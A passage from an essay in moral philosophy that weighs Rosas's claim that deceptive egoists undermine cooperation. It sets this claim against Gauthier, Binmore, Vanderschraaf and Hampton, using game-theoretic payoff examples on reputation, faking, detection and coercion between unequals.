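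Game theorists usually reply that real dealings rarely have a known last round, so the argument has no round to start from. Someone who secretly knows he is leaving can still cheat, but the harm is limited. Suppose in each round one person in ten learns that it is his last and cheats, and nobody else can tell who he is. Anyone who cooperates with a partner then expects 9/10 of 2/3, or 0.60, which is still far better than 1/3. People who are staying have nearly as much to lose as before, so they go on cooperating until their own last round.

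Everyone in this community is an egoist who will cheat in their last round, yet cooperation survives, with a tenth of its proceeds lost. Last-round cheating alone therefore doesn't produce the collapse that Rosas predicts. However, egoists would have to forgo any deal large enough to tempt even those who are staying to cheat, unless they could split it into smaller deals or demand security.

### Neighbours, boycotts and records

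In *Why do people cooperate?*, the economist Binmore (2006) argues that self-interested people can cooperate without reading each other's minds, a position he calls "Hobbism". He rejects the idea that people reliably reveal their strategic dispositions, because any newspaper contains accounts of successful deceit. In his view, cooperation lasts because people who live close together watch one another anyway. His own neighbours in a small village enjoyed keeping track of his movements. Punishing others need not be a great burden either, since a group can begin with mild sanctions and increase them slowly, and anyone who goes on treating an outsider as an insider may lose his own standing. Binmore accepts that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, but he doesn't think cooperation depends on this.

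One of Binmore's examples comes from the Orma, an East African people whose villages collect contributions for projects such as schools. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger reported that villagers strictly enforce these contributions, whereas national and cross-regional collections are corrupt. Binmore thinks a Hobbist would expect this. It fits his account of small communities well, but it also suggests that restraint weakens quickly once people can no longer watch what happens to the money.

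He also has a model in which players cooperate almost until the end, though they know when it will come. Eight employers and nine workers deal anonymously for a fixed number of periods. A low wage gives the employer and the worker 1/10 each. A worker paid a high wage can work hard, which gives each of them 9/10, or shirk, which gives the worker 1 and the employer nothing. If all the players are egoists and know it, employers offer low wages throughout. But suppose each player has one chance in eight of being a reciprocator, who pays well and works hard until he sees anyone do otherwise. Egoists can then do best by paying well and working hard too, until the final period, when the egoistic workers shirk. If one of them shirked earlier, an egoistic employer would usually overlook it, but a reciprocator would post a low wage in the next period. The other employers would see this and follow,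 so a worker who shirks early risks lowering wages for everyone, including himself, even though nobody can tell who he is.

The model needs only a few people who do not calculate, but this is still a concession to Rosas, because a population made up entirely of known egoists would not cooperate in this market. Binmore thinks the people who do not calculate are simply more used to following everyday norms. He also finds cheating at the end in a laboratory labour market run by the economist Ernst Fehr and colleagues. In 16 of the 26 final rounds in which a worker could repay a generous wage, the worker made the least effort possible. In the other ten, workers did more than the minimum even though no later round could reward them, which Binmore's account of self-interest explains less easily.

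In larger communities partners change, so a victim cannot do all the punishing alone. Vanderschraaf models people who can cooperate, cheat or refuse to deal with a partner. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, an onlooker may not be able to tell whether someone is cheating a partner or punishing one. Refusing to deal removes this confusion. In the strategy he takes from Hume, people keep agreements with those in good standing and refuse to deal with anyone else, and a person who deals with a known cheat also loses good standing. With the standard payoffs, and a partner for everyone in every round, this strategy works under the same condition as before, *d* ≥ 1/2.

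People can follow this strategy only if they know who has cheated. In a model of medieval trade fairs that Vanderschraaf discusses, a merchant could take a complaint to a judge for a fee, and a trader whom the judge found guilty had to pay compensation or lose the right to trade there. Credit bureaus now give lenders similar information about borrowers. The need for such information may also help answer an old question about why Hobbes's people would need a sovereign if fear for their reputations already made them keep their covenants. Perhaps they need an institution that spreads reliable information, even if it never uses force.

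Gossip is a poor substitute, at least in Vanderschraaf's simulations. He started from a model by Gaylord and D'Andria in which agents move around a grid, deal with those they meet and exchange blacklists. Half of them keep agreements with anyone not on their list, and the other half always cheat but never lie about it. The honest half does far better over 500 rounds. Vanderschraaf then had the cheats cheat only a third of the time and put their own victims on their blacklists. With the population still evenly split, the cheats now did better throughout, because honest agents were refusing to deal with innocent ones. Honest agents eventually overtook the cheats when they made up three quarters of the population, but lost more and more when they made up only a quarter. The loss from being cheated was twice the gain from cooperation, which is harsher than the standard payoffs, so the exact proportions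 should not be taken too seriously.

Permanent exclusion is also dangerous if people make mistakes, because eventually everyone will have a breach on their record. More forgiving rules let offenders earn back their standing, but the record has to show when each offence happened.

### The exceptions that remain

Shared records make it harder for Rosas's cheat to disappear. If he has to move to a community that does not trust newcomers at first, he loses the benefits of cooperation until it does. With *d* at 0.9, two rounds without cooperation are enough to make an ordinary breach unprofitable. Deterring a breach five times the usual size would take eight rounds, and honest newcomers would have to wait just as long. No waiting period deters someone who is about to die, or who has taken enough to need no more partners.

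Breaches that nobody can trace are harder to prevent. Vanderschraaf imagines an "Invisible Foole" who can always conceal his identity, and notes that a robber in disguise or a thief with a stolen card number comes fairly close. Such a person still needs people willing to deal with him, so he may have a reason to hold back if his victims respond by trusting everyone less, as the reciprocating employers do in Binmore's model. But in a large community the loss of trust takes a long time to affect him, and Vanderschraaf accepts that the Foole has no guarantee that people will respond this way.

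In *La evolución de la moral contractual*, an earlier version of his argument, Rosas (2011) maintains that the Foole and the Knave can succeed only as parasites on people who keep agreements unconditionally. Yet a Knave could also cheat another Knave who wrongly believed that the breach would be discovered. A community of only Knaves would still cooperate where discovery was likely enough, and they could learn from a partner's clean record how he behaves when observed, whatever his motives. They would refuse any exchange that both parties knew nobody could ever check, even if both would have gained from it. They would also sometimes be cheated by a partner who alone knew that he could cheat safely or that the exchange was his last.

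## The view that egoists will deceive and cooperation will fail

A community of Knaves would go on trading wherever cheats were likely enough to be caught. Rosas, however, thinks that egoists whose intentions are hard to read will learn to look trustworthy when they are not. Others will then stop trusting appearances, and cooperation will end. The danger is greatest in dealings like the cap exchange, where Rose has to judge Bill beforehand because she can do little to him afterwards.

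### Earlier versions of the argument

Rosas finds the basic idea among the Sophists of Plato's *Republic*. They held that justice is only a second-best policy for a self-interested person, who does better by deceiving or coercing others when he can. Rosas also credits two modern writers, Gibson and Gauthier. Gibson's *Rationality* (1977) appeared nine years before Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*.

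According to a later critic of Gauthier, Gibson argued that rational agents have an interest in undermining one another's rationality, because competitors stand to gain by it. That claim is broader than Rosas needs. When Bill writes that he has posted his cap, he gives Rose a false premise and relies on her to reason well from it. He could also hurry or flatter her until she stopped thinking about the risk, which might lose her the cap without relying on her to reason correctly.

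In a 1975 article, Gauthier did not allow for straightforward maximizers who pass as constrained ones. He reasoned that a constrained maximizer has some chance of making and carrying out an agreement, "whereas the straightforward maximizer has no such probability". Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, objects that some chance is not enough, because a constrained maximizer must detect cheats often enough to make up for the times they exploit her. With the standard payoffs, that means more than half the time. Heath's correction covers only what the constrained maximizer loses to cheats, while Gauthier's 1986 formula also includes what the cheats gain, through *q*, the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a cheat for an honest person.

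According to Rosas, Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral*, objected that Gauthier still does not properly allow for deceit as a strategy. Egoists will change *q* by manipulating the signs, so that others seem to detect a cooperative disposition that isn't there.

Rosas also adopts Sayre-McCord's claim that cultivating a moral reputation purely for its usefulness is essentially deceptive. This seems right about the Knave, who wants people to believe that he would behave just as well unobserved. It is less convincing about Binmore's villagers, whose contributions to the school mislead nobody if everybody knows they contribute because the neighbours are watching.

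Rosas developed his own version over about a decade, beginning with a 2004 article on mind-reading and deception. In the 2011 article he presents it as a way to decide between two theories of morality as a contract. The parties keep the rules out of self-interest in the Hobbesian theory, and out of respect for one another as persons in the theory he calls Kantian, though he disclaims any close reading of Kant. Evolutionary accounts of cooperation had left unclear which motive natural selection favoured, and Rosas thinks the fallibility of mind-reading can settle the question.

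Rosas uses three thought experiments in which natural selection replaces rational choice, because each type of agent multiplies in proportion to its payoffs. He reasons through the results without computer simulation. If cooperation dies out among egoists but survives when some agents have a motive of fairness, he takes this as evidence that morality requires that motive.

### Egoists who can hide nothing

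In the first case, everyone is an egoist and everyone's intentions are transparent. Bill and Rose stand at the same postbox, each holding a parcel. If Bill even thinks of holding his back, Rose sees this and holds hers back too. He can therefore get a payoff of 2/3 if they both post or 1/3 if neither does, but he can't get 1 by holding back while she posts. Bill intends to post his cap and does, and Rose does the same with her parcel.

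Rosas calls the result "a perfect imitation of a moral world", in which no one exploits anyone even though there are no altruists. He adds that its inhabitants would not praise altruism or condemn selfishness, because a selfish partner would be as safe as any other. He concludes that deceit harms cooperation far more than selfishness does.

Rosas describes this as essentially Gauthier's argument, but the two differ in an important way. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, imagines a prisoner's dilemma in which each player may revise a choice after learning the other's. A referee carries out the choices once neither player wants to revise. Nobody can defect alone under these rules, so even a straightforward maximizer does best to cooperate. McClennen accepts that a constrained maximizer in this game may be just a straightforward one "in a more effective guise".

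Rosas's transparent egoists are in much the same position. Unlike Gauthier's constrained maximizer, they never turn down the payoff for exploiting someone, because it is never available to them. When one party has to act first, as with Hume's farmers, seeing the other's second thoughts afterwards doesn't protect the one who has already acted. In such cases Rosas's transparent world depends on egoists who can carry out an intention after it has stopped being profitable.

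### Egoists who learn to fake

Suppose now that all these agents suddenly become translucent. At first nobody tries to mislead anyone, but people sometimes misjudge each other because faces and voices are imperfect guides to intentions.

Egoists soon learn to exploit the errors people make in reading each other's intentions. Perhaps people who mean to post their caps tend to look relaxed and ask practical questions about the parcel. Bill learns to do both while planning to keep his cap. He only has to fake an intention to cooperate. He doesn't need to pretend to care about Rose, who wouldn't believe him anyway, since nobody in this world cares about anyone else.

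Once one egoist succeeds at this, every other egoist has a reason to copy him. The signs become less reliable, until most people who seem ready to cooperate are cheats. People stop believing the signs in doubtful cases, and eventually they treat every cooperative act as a trick. When nobody cooperates, deceit is pointless too, because there is nobody left to exploit.

Gauthier's formula shows how faking affects the payoffs. If half the population are constrained maximizers (*r* = 1/2), and two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability 0.8, then with the standard payoffs a constrained maximizer expects (1.4 − *q*/2)/3 and a straightforward maximizer expects (1 + *q*)/3. Only *q* changes as straightforward maximizers get better at faking.

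| Chance that a cheat passes as honest (*q*) | Constrained maximizer expects | Straightforward maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

When *q* is 0.2, honesty yields 0.43 and cheating yields 0.40. If faking raises *q* to 0.4, cheating yields 0.47 and honesty yields 0.40. A much smaller increase would be enough to favor cheating, because it does as well as honesty once cheats deceive slightly more than one honest person in four.

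Rosas places the turning point where people who seem cooperative are more likely than not to be cheats. With these payoffs, that is indeed when Rose should stop trusting anybody. In the table, this happens only at 0.80, where a constrained maximizer gets no more than the 0.33 she would have got by keeping her cap. But cooperation is already in trouble at 0.40, where she still gains by trusting people who look honest, yet cheats gain more and so become more common.

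If *q* stays at 0.4, cheats do better than constrained maximizers in every mixed population, so the share of constrained maximizers keeps falling toward the turning point. Once their share reaches a third, they get no more than 0.33 by trusting people who look honest. They then stop cooperating, and everyone gets 0.33 from then on. With these numbers, the collapse that Rosas describes happens even though cheats never become very good at deceiving people.

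Rosas also expects faking to make people worse than random at reading one another. Faking can make a sign worthless, and for a while it could even make the sign wrong more often than right, but rational observers would come to notice this. If a sign misled them six times in ten, they could assume the opposite of what it suggested and be right six times in ten.

The 2011 article describes another way cooperation could end. Rosas supposes that egoists gradually replace all the fair-minded people in a mixed population. At first nobody can be sure that the fair-minded people have gone, because every egoist still has to appear fair-minded and "invests" in some genuine cooperation to attract partners. Cooperation ends only when it becomes obvious that everyone is selfish and false.

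This resembles Binmore's labour market, where egoists paid good wages and worked hard because each person they dealt with might have been a reciprocator. Rosas's population has no reciprocators left, but the belief that some remain has the same effect while it lasts. It could last for some time, since an egoist who wants to preserve it must cooperate in most of the dealings that others can observe.

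### Must faking outrun detection?

The decline depends on cheats getting better at deceiving while their victims get no better at detecting them, and Rosas gives no reason to expect this. In the 2011 article he describes an arms race in which better imitation leads to better detection, but only after he has added fair-minded agents. The egoists in the second thought experiment are also rational, and each loses 1/3 whenever someone deceives them, so they have an obvious reason to become harder to fool.

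The payoffs do give the pretender more reason to improve. When he deceives Rose, he gets 1 instead of 1/3, so he gains twice as much as she loses. But an honest person who judges others well also finds more honest partners, and this is worth as much to her as avoiding a cheat. It is hard to say in the abstract which side would put in more effort or get more for it.

Rose can protect herself without becoming a better judge of faces if she asks for more evidence before she trusts anyone, though she will then turn away some honest partners. Suppose that *q* has risen to 0.4 and that constrained maximizers become more cautious in response. Two of them now recognise each other only half the time, but only one cheat in ten fools them. They still expect 0.40, because they lose as much from missed exchanges as they gain by avoiding cheats. But the cheats' payoff falls from 0.47 to 0.37, so honesty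 is again the better policy.

Caution works only if it keeps out many more cheats than honest people. If the stricter standard had let in two cheats in ten, constrained maximizers would have expected 0.38 and cheats 0.40. To choose the right standard, people also have to know roughly how well cheats can fake. Heath similarly argues that Gauthier's condition is more demanding than it looks, because the players must be able to detect dispositions and how well each can do so must be common knowledge among them. People would probably not know yet about a recent improvement in faking.

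The effort of deceiving people also matters. A pretender has to rehearse, remember what he has told to whom, and perform for people who may be cheats themselves. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2014) includes this effort in a formal model. Its effect is already visible in the cap exchange.

Suppose that faking raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.4 and costs a cheat 0.05 in every meeting. When half the population is honest, faking brings him an extra 0.067, so it is worthwhile. As honest people become rarer, more of his meetings are with other cheats, and faking brings in less. Once fewer than three people in eight are honest, the extra income no longer covers the cost, and cheats stop faking. *q* then falls back to 0.2, and honest people earn more than cheats as long as more than a third of the population is honest. The honest share therefore grows again until faking becomes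 worthwhile, and it settles at about three in eight.

In this example, faking stops being worthwhile before cooperation has disappeared, so cooperation survives. But this depends on the cost of faking. If it were 0.04 instead of 0.05, cheats would keep faking until only three people in ten were honest. By then honesty would do worse than cheating even if the cheats stopped faking, so it would keep declining until it disappeared. If faking costs nothing, as Rosas implicitly assumes, nothing in the example stops cheats from faking before cooperation disappears. Rosas describes something that can happen to a population of translucent agents, but his claim that cooperation is "bound to disappear" depends on the cost of faking and the quality of detection, which he does not specify.

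### Can an egoist bind himself?

Rosas says that rational egoists would "predictably" adopt deception. This is true of straightforward maximizers, who will deceive whenever it benefits them. But Gauthier's egoist can instead become a constrained maximizer. When half the population is honest and *q* is 0.2, this is the better choice for her, and if she keeps to it she has no use for faking.

Rosas does not argue that this is impossible. In the transparent world, he lets egoists form an intention to cooperate and carry it through. When they become translucent, he lets them only pretend to have one, although their motives are the same. He could reply that their circumstances have changed, since an egoist whom others can misread no longer needs the real intention. But that holds only if pretending leaves the egoist better off, and at *q* = 0.2 it doesn't. To rule out constrained maximizers at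 every level of *q*, he would have to show that no egoist can become one.

There are reasons to doubt that an egoist can constrain himself to cooperate. Mintoff points out that the parties to a prisoner's dilemma cannot physically bind themselves. Odysseus had a rope and strong sailors to keep him from steering towards the Sirens, but nothing stops Bill from keeping his cap, so the constraint must work through Bill's own choices. Heath complains that Gauthier focuses on what agents ought to do and never specifies how they would bring this about.

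McClennen proposes one answer, which he calls resolute choice. A resolute person makes a plan and, when the time comes to act, prefers to do what the plan requires because it is part of the plan. If Bill is resolute and has agreed to post his cap, he will then prefer posting it to keeping it, and he will act on that preference. McClennen admits that most theorists would resist this, but he thinks that preferences that depend on context in this way can be useful, and that they are rational if they are useful.

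Resolute choice would change the case of Rosas's cheat, who plans his last round and then disappears. According to McClennen, constrained and straightforward maximizers can both be expected to play tit-for-tat in a finite series of dealings, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move. They differ in the last round, when the constrained maximizer cooperates if he expects his partner to be one too. The cheat's plan to defect at the end therefore identifies him as a straightforward maximizer. Straightforward maximizers endanger everyone else, but their existence does not show that every rational egoist would be one.

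More radically, an egoist might change what he wants. MacIntosh discusses "rational self-alteration" in *Preference's Progress*, and argues elsewhere that it is rational to treat something else as one's aim when doing so would advance the original one. If so, someone who lived among good judges of character might have a selfish reason to become fair-minded. Few people can start caring about a stranger just by deciding to, but people can choose friends and habits that will make them more considerate in a few years.

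An egoist who succeeded in this would no longer be an egoist, and Rosas would be right that her cooperation now rested on a social preference. But he and Hampton would be wrong that rational agents who take no interest in each other could never choose to acquire such a preference. They could acquire it out of self-interest as well as through natural selection.

Egoists who could change themselves would not necessarily become honest. Parfit (2001) thinks it would be best to appear trustworthy while remaining prudent, and when *q* is 0.4, an egoist would do better to become a good actor than an honest person.

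The better choice depends on other people. Morton (1993), reviewing the 1991 collection of essays on Gauthier that includes Sayre-McCord's and Hampton's, took something like this to be the book's central lesson. He wrote that what is most rational for one person may depend on the kind of people around her and on the kind of person she is disposed to become. This counts against Gauthier insofar as he recommends constraint to rational agents in general, and equally against the claim that rational agents without social preferences will always choose deceit.

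### Fair-minded people and their imitators

Rosas's last thought experiment adds a substantial number of people who value fairness for its own sake. He concedes in the 2011 article that so many could not plausibly appear at once, and he begins at a point where evolution has already produced them. They cooperate only with people they recognise as fair. They do not deceive others, because that would offend their sense of fairness.

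In this population, a cooperative act may be sincere, though it may still be bait. Everyone, including egoists, wants sincere partners. Fair-minded people therefore deal mostly with one another and prosper, while egoists survive by imitating them. Rosas thinks this is why people value fairness so highly and condemn selfishness. He also finds support in Hume, who says that a man whose heart does not rebel at the Knave's maxims has "lost a considerable motive to virtue". Rosas takes this to mean that the Knave reasons perfectly well and lacks only the motive.

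However, fair-minded people, as Rosas describes them, behave exactly like constrained maximizers. They cooperate with those they take to be of their own kind and refuse everyone else, so the formula gives them the same payoffs. With half the population fair-minded and *q* at 0.4, their expected payoff is 0.40 and the cheats' is 0.47, so natural selection would eliminate them just as it eliminates Gauthier's egoists. Better motives would help them only if those motives also made them easier to recognise or their imitators easier to catch.

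Rosas recognizes that he now relies on translucency after rejecting it as a basis for cooperation among egoists. He replies that the signs were unreliable because everyone faked them, and fair-minded people do not fake. In the 2011 article, he says that the mere existence of fair-minded people raises the rate of correct identifications.

This is true, but it is not enough for Rosas's argument. Suppose that six people in ten are fair-minded and that cheats imitate them perfectly. An observer who takes everyone to be fair will be right 60 per cent of the time, which is better than chance by Rosas's definition, even though she cannot tell fair people from cheats. If all the fair-minded people trust everyone they meet, each has an expected payoff of 0.40, while a cheat has one of 0.73. Honest people are protected when they recognise each other much more often than cheats fool them. Having more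 honest people around reduces the difference required but does not create it.

His other reason is better. When some people are fair and others only pretend to be, there is an objective difference for observers to discover. Two egoists, one of whom intends to cooperate today, may differ only in a plan that either could drop tomorrow. A fair-minded person differs from a pretender in how she treats people over many years, including people who can do nothing for her. A pretender can copy any one thing she does, but only by giving up some profitable opportunities, so the more he copies, the less he gains by pretending.

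Rosas thinks imitation and detection each drove improvements in the other, so that people came to weigh many pieces of evidence about a person's character before deciding how to act. But every sign that observers learn to use becomes worth faking, and he has no argument that detection stays ahead. He acknowledges that his model assumes mind-reading accurate enough for selection to favour fairness, though he rejected nearly the same assumption when Gauthier made it about constrained maximizers.

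Rosas suggests that selection might have linked the disposition to be fair with the ability to recognise it in others. The link could have begun among relatives, if early humans identified their kin partly by helpful behaviour and helped those who behaved that way. They would later have extended the habit to helpful strangers. Since someone may help others only to exploit them later, Rosas adds that people must use several kinds of evidence to judge character. Such a link would make fair-minded people look carefully before they trust anyone, but an egoist could still display whatever they were looking for.

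A different problem is that a few honest people scattered among egoists do badly. Starting among relatives would help, because if relatives mostly dealt with one another, fair-minded people could meet each other much more often than their share of the whole population would suggest. Rosas has a possible account of how fairness became common, whereas Gauthier's agents have to find a selfish reason to go first.

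If the chances of recognition and of being fooled stay at 0.8 and 0.2, the advantage of honesty grows as honest people become more common, so the last cheats should die out. Rosas's mixed society, in which some cheats survive as parasites, is still possible, but it requires honest people to become less vigilant as cheats become rarer. For example, if nine people in ten were honest and had become careless enough for a cheat to fool them 38 per cent of the time, both types would do equally well, at about 0.56.

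The dispute with Gauthier then depends on what observers can recognise. If people reveal their fairness through involuntary signs that no calculating person can produce, Rosas has a reason to think that social preferences succeed where constrained maximization fails. If they reveal only a settled disposition to keep agreements, a constrained maximizer would reveal it too, and her self-interest would not prevent cooperation.

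## The view that coercion is rational between unequals

Being a good judge of character protects Rose only if she can refuse to deal with people she distrusts. If Bill is strong enough to take her cap by force, she can lose it even if she reads him perfectly. The philosopher Jean Hampton argued that a much stronger party has no dependable self-interested reason to treat a weaker one as a partner. She set out the contrast behind this argument in "Two Faces of Contractarian Thought" (1991), the essay Rosas cites, and applied it a year later to the work of the legal philosopher Jules Coleman.

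### People who are useful and people who are in the way

Coleman wanted to justify the institutions of a liberal market society by appealing to rationality alone. Markets need rules against force and fraud, and he argued that everyone has reason to accept such rules because everyone gains from the stable society they make possible. Hampton, in *Rational Choice and the Law* (1992), replies that some people may gain more by leaving others out.

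Rational choice theorists usually think that reason finds the means to a person's ends but does not set the ends themselves. If so, a stranger matters to someone only if he happens to care about her for her own sake or has a use for her. Few people feel warmly towards all of humanity, so most people value most strangers only for their usefulness, and a rational egoist values everyone this way.

Some people are of no use to a self-interested agent. Hampton writes that white settlers in nineteenth-century California deliberately tried to exterminate Native Americans because this was a way to seize land with the least danger to themselves. The settlers wanted the land and did not need its inhabitants as partners. Given those interests and enough power, the killing could be perfectly rational.

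Hampton's slave owner, by contrast, has a use for his slaves, and he avoids killing or badly injuring them for the same reason that he looks after his best milking cow. But he finds it ridiculous that he should respect them as equals or let them own property. The slaves may gain something from him too, if the alternative is starvation or death. Hampton concludes that people can benefit from one another without respecting one another, so the prospect of mutual gain does not by itself rule out force.

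Her slave owner believes that his slaves are naturally inferior to him, but a rational egoist only needs to be able to make people work for less than they would freely accept.

A powerful egoist may still choose not to use force, since guards are expensive and free workers may produce more than slaves. Hampton argues that the egoist's decision depends on such costs, and that the egoist makes no mistake in reasoning if the costs favour slavery.

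### What the contract takes for granted

Coleman would condemn both the settlers and the slave owner. According to Hampton, he can do so only because he relies on an unacknowledged moral assumption. He tests a set of rules by asking whether everyone could agree to them if they were all rational. But a slave owner sees no need for his slaves' agreement. Anyone who thinks it necessary already believes that no person is naturally subordinate to another, and that everybody's interests should enter the bargain on the same terms. Coleman cannot use the contract to prove these beliefs, because his test already depends on them.

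Hampton also makes the point in terms of property. People can bargain only with what is theirs, so a slave cannot sell his labour to a man who already owns it. The parties to an original contract must therefore already have rights, including rights over themselves.

Hampton therefore distinguishes two kinds of contract theory. In the Hobbesian kind, good rules are those that serve the interests people happen to have. In the Kantian kind, the imagined agreement is a way to work out which rules respect each person's equal worth. Kant gives the example of a law that makes some people masters by birth, which is unjust because the people as a whole could not possibly consent to it. Hampton thinks Coleman, who presents himself as a Hobbesian, is really a Kantian.

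The two kinds of theory also differ over what "rational" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Kantian view holds that rationality itself requires respect for persons. By that definition, a slave owner is irrational however well he calculates his own interests. But the definition does not settle whether using force would benefit him.

The assumption of equal worth also leaves open who should be included. Hampton concedes that the contract method excludes no member of a society but cannot determine who the society's members are. For example, the Californian settlers could have agreed fairly among themselves on how to divide the land they had seized.

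A determined Hobbesian could accept all this and say that the contract covers only people strong enough to be worth bargaining with. Hampton's argument shows that he has not justified a liberal society, but not that he is inconsistent. It is more doubtful whether she can give him a reason to respect everyone. In *The Intrinsic Worth of Persons*, a review of a collection of her essays, Matravers calls "Two Faces" arguably her best work on the subject, though the collection leaves it out. He finds that she repeatedly tries in the essays to combine Hobbes's outlook with a belief in the intrinsic worth of persons, and he does not think she succeeds.

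Rosas (2013), in *Preferencias sociales y egoísmo racional*, accepts Hampton's criticism of the Hobbesian theory without relying on Kant's view of reason. Rosas argues that people treat one another as ends because evolution has given them emotions of empathy, and that calling this a rational capacity would be a distortion. A rational egoist has neither these emotions nor a commitment to equal worth, so neither can restrain him.

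### Bluffs and sincere threats

Hampton's slave owner does not need to mislead anyone about his intentions. Rosas's claim that misreading makes coercion rational fits a bluffer better.

Suppose a man tells a shopkeeper to pay him 2 or he will do damage that costs her 6. If she thinks there is a probability *t* that he will carry out the threat, she expects to lose 6*t* by refusing. She should therefore pay if *t* is more than one third, and in that case he can collect 2 even if he is bluffing.

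Suppose half the people who make this threat are sincere, and the shopkeeper knows this. The table shows what happens as she gets better at telling who is sincere.

| How often she judges a threat correctly | Her average loss | Average payment to a bluffer | Average payment to a sincere coercer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

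If the target cannot tell sincere coercers from bluffers, she pays everyone who threatens her, because each threat has a one in two chance of being sincere. At 80 per cent accuracy, she pays only those who seem sincere, so she sometimes pays a bluffer and sometimes refuses a sincere coercer and suffers the damage. If she never makes mistakes, she pays bluffers nothing but still pays 2 to every sincere coercer.

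A sincere coercer therefore benefits when his victims read him perfectly, because he collects every time without the trouble of attacking. He could also ask for more, since a shopkeeper who is certain that he will attack should pay up to 6 to prevent it, while one who thinks the chance is only a half should pay no more than 3.

But an egoist needs a reason to carry out his threat once the victim has refused. As Binmore (1988) points out in *Social Contract II*, "to announce a commitment is not to make a commitment". Threats matter in a bargain between self-interested people only if the person threatened has a reason to believe them.

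Power can explain this. Suppose the man could carry off goods worth 3 by attacking the shop. If the effort and danger of fighting amount to a loss of 2 for him, he gains 1 by attacking. He would rather be given the 2 he asked for, but he will attack if the shopkeeper refuses. If fighting means a loss of 4, attacking leaves him 1 worse off, so an egoist who makes the threat is bluffing unless something forces him to carry it out. Better mind-reading would therefore end threats from people who would lose by fighting, but it would not protect the shopkeeper from those who would gain.

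Parfit's islander defended herself against sincere threats by becoming someone who ignored them. This works if the coercer wants only her obedience and can see that he will not get it. The shopkeeper couldn't protect herself this way, because a man who loses little by using force gains from attacking her even if he knows she will never pay. Ignoring threats could not have protected Native Californians from settlers who wanted their land, either.

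So misreading explains only part of coercion, and Rosas partly recognises this. In the chapter that links coercion to misreading, he also lists equal power as a separate condition for cooperation, then assumes there is no coercion so that he can examine deceit.

He also says there that an unfair division of the proceeds is not cooperation, even if both parties gain. On this definition a master and a slave cannot cooperate, however stable and productive their arrangement is. In the Spanish article he mentions that the biologist Robert Trivers thought cooperation would not evolve between players of different power, although Trivers knew that primates in hierarchical groups work together and share the benefits unequally. All of them gain, but the dominant animals gain more. The claim that cooperation fails between unequals therefore depends partly on how Rosas defines cooperation. Hampton's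 version avoids this problem, because she grants that both sides may gain and objects to how one treats the other.

### Hobbes on equality

Hobbes answered that people are roughly equal in power, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody is safe enough to live by force alone. This argument does not depend on anybody's moral worth.

A small chance of revenge may be enough to deter an attack, even when the attacker is stronger than the victim. The man who can easily use force gains 1 by raiding the shop. If the shopkeeper's friends might later take revenge and leave him 20 worse off, the raid is a bad idea when the chance of revenge is more than one in twenty.

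Rosas treats the difficulty of reading intentions as an opportunity for exploiters, but their victims can use it too. A secret plot can succeed only if its target fails to notice it, so a slave owner who could read his slaves' intentions without error would be much safer than one who could not.

Alliances are less reliable protection, because strong people can also form them. Hobbes's argument works best for individuals, who have to sleep and can be outnumbered. The Californian settlers acted as a group, and so did slave owners, who could rely on one another and on the law. One group may be so much stronger than another that no plot or alliance within the weaker group seriously endangers the stronger one.

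Hampton thinks that Hobbes's equality is abstract rather than physical, and that his contract therefore also relies on a hidden belief in equal standing. Hobbes's remarks about plots and alliances do not fit this reading well, since they concern how easily people can be killed. The reading fits better with his argument that, even if nature had made people unequal, everyone ought to acknowledge equality for the sake of peace, because those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This argument gives a strong group a selfish reason to treat a weaker one as equal only if it needs the weaker group to agree to peace.

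Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist them or make them feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humans would owe these creatures no justice but ought to treat them gently out of humanity, a motive that an egoist lacks.

### Gauthier's proviso and the slaves who stopped serving

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) seeks an agreement that would constrain people of unequal power without assuming that they care about each other. He therefore limits what they may do before they bargain. He calls this limit the proviso, after John Locke's condition that anyone who takes something from nature must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

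*Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) quotes Gauthier's central formulation, which forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". Someone is worse off in this sense if she has less than she could have expected in the other person's absence. A person may still make others worse off if that is the only way to avoid being made worse off by dealing with them.

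Both of Hampton's cases violate the proviso. Native Californians would have done better if the settlers had never come, and slaves would do better with no master. The proviso also gives each person a right to his own body and abilities, since he could have used these if nobody else had been there. But it doesn't require anyone to help others. Gauthier distinguishes making a person worse off from failing to make her better off, so a rich man who lets a stranger starve has not violated it.

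To explain why a rational person would insist on the proviso, Gauthier tells a parable about a society of masters and slaves. The masters have to spend a great deal on forcing the slaves to work. Both sides could gain if the masters gave up force and the slaves served them willingly in return for somewhat better treatment. They make this bargain, but once the masters give up force, the former slaves see that they have no reason to go on serving.

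In an invented example, a master gets 10 from a slave's work, spends 4 of it on overseers and keeps 6, while the slave is left with 1. If they lived apart, the master would have 3 and the slave 4.

| Arrangement | Master gets | Slave or former slave gets |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery with overseers | 6 | 1 |
| No overseers, but the slave goes on serving | 8 | 3 |
| They live apart | 3 | 4 |
| They work together and share the gain over living apart | 5 | 6 |

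Dismissing the overseers saves 4, which the bargain splits equally, so each side is 2 better off than under slavery. But once the overseers have gone, the former slave can leave and have 4 instead of 3.

A constrained maximizer in the former slave's place would not keep this agreement, because she keeps only fair ones, a disposition Gauthier calls narrow compliance. Gauthier thinks a fair bargain cannot start from a position that one party reached by taking advantage of the other. He therefore rejects the economist James Buchanan's proposal that bargaining should start from whatever people would get without cooperating, which may include the results of robbery and enslavement. He also rejects John Harsanyi's proposal that it should start from what each would get if they carried out their threats. Compared with living apart, working together produces an extra 4. If the master and the slave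 bargain from that starting point and divide the gain equally, the master gets 5 and the worker gets 6.

### Whether a master has reason to accept it

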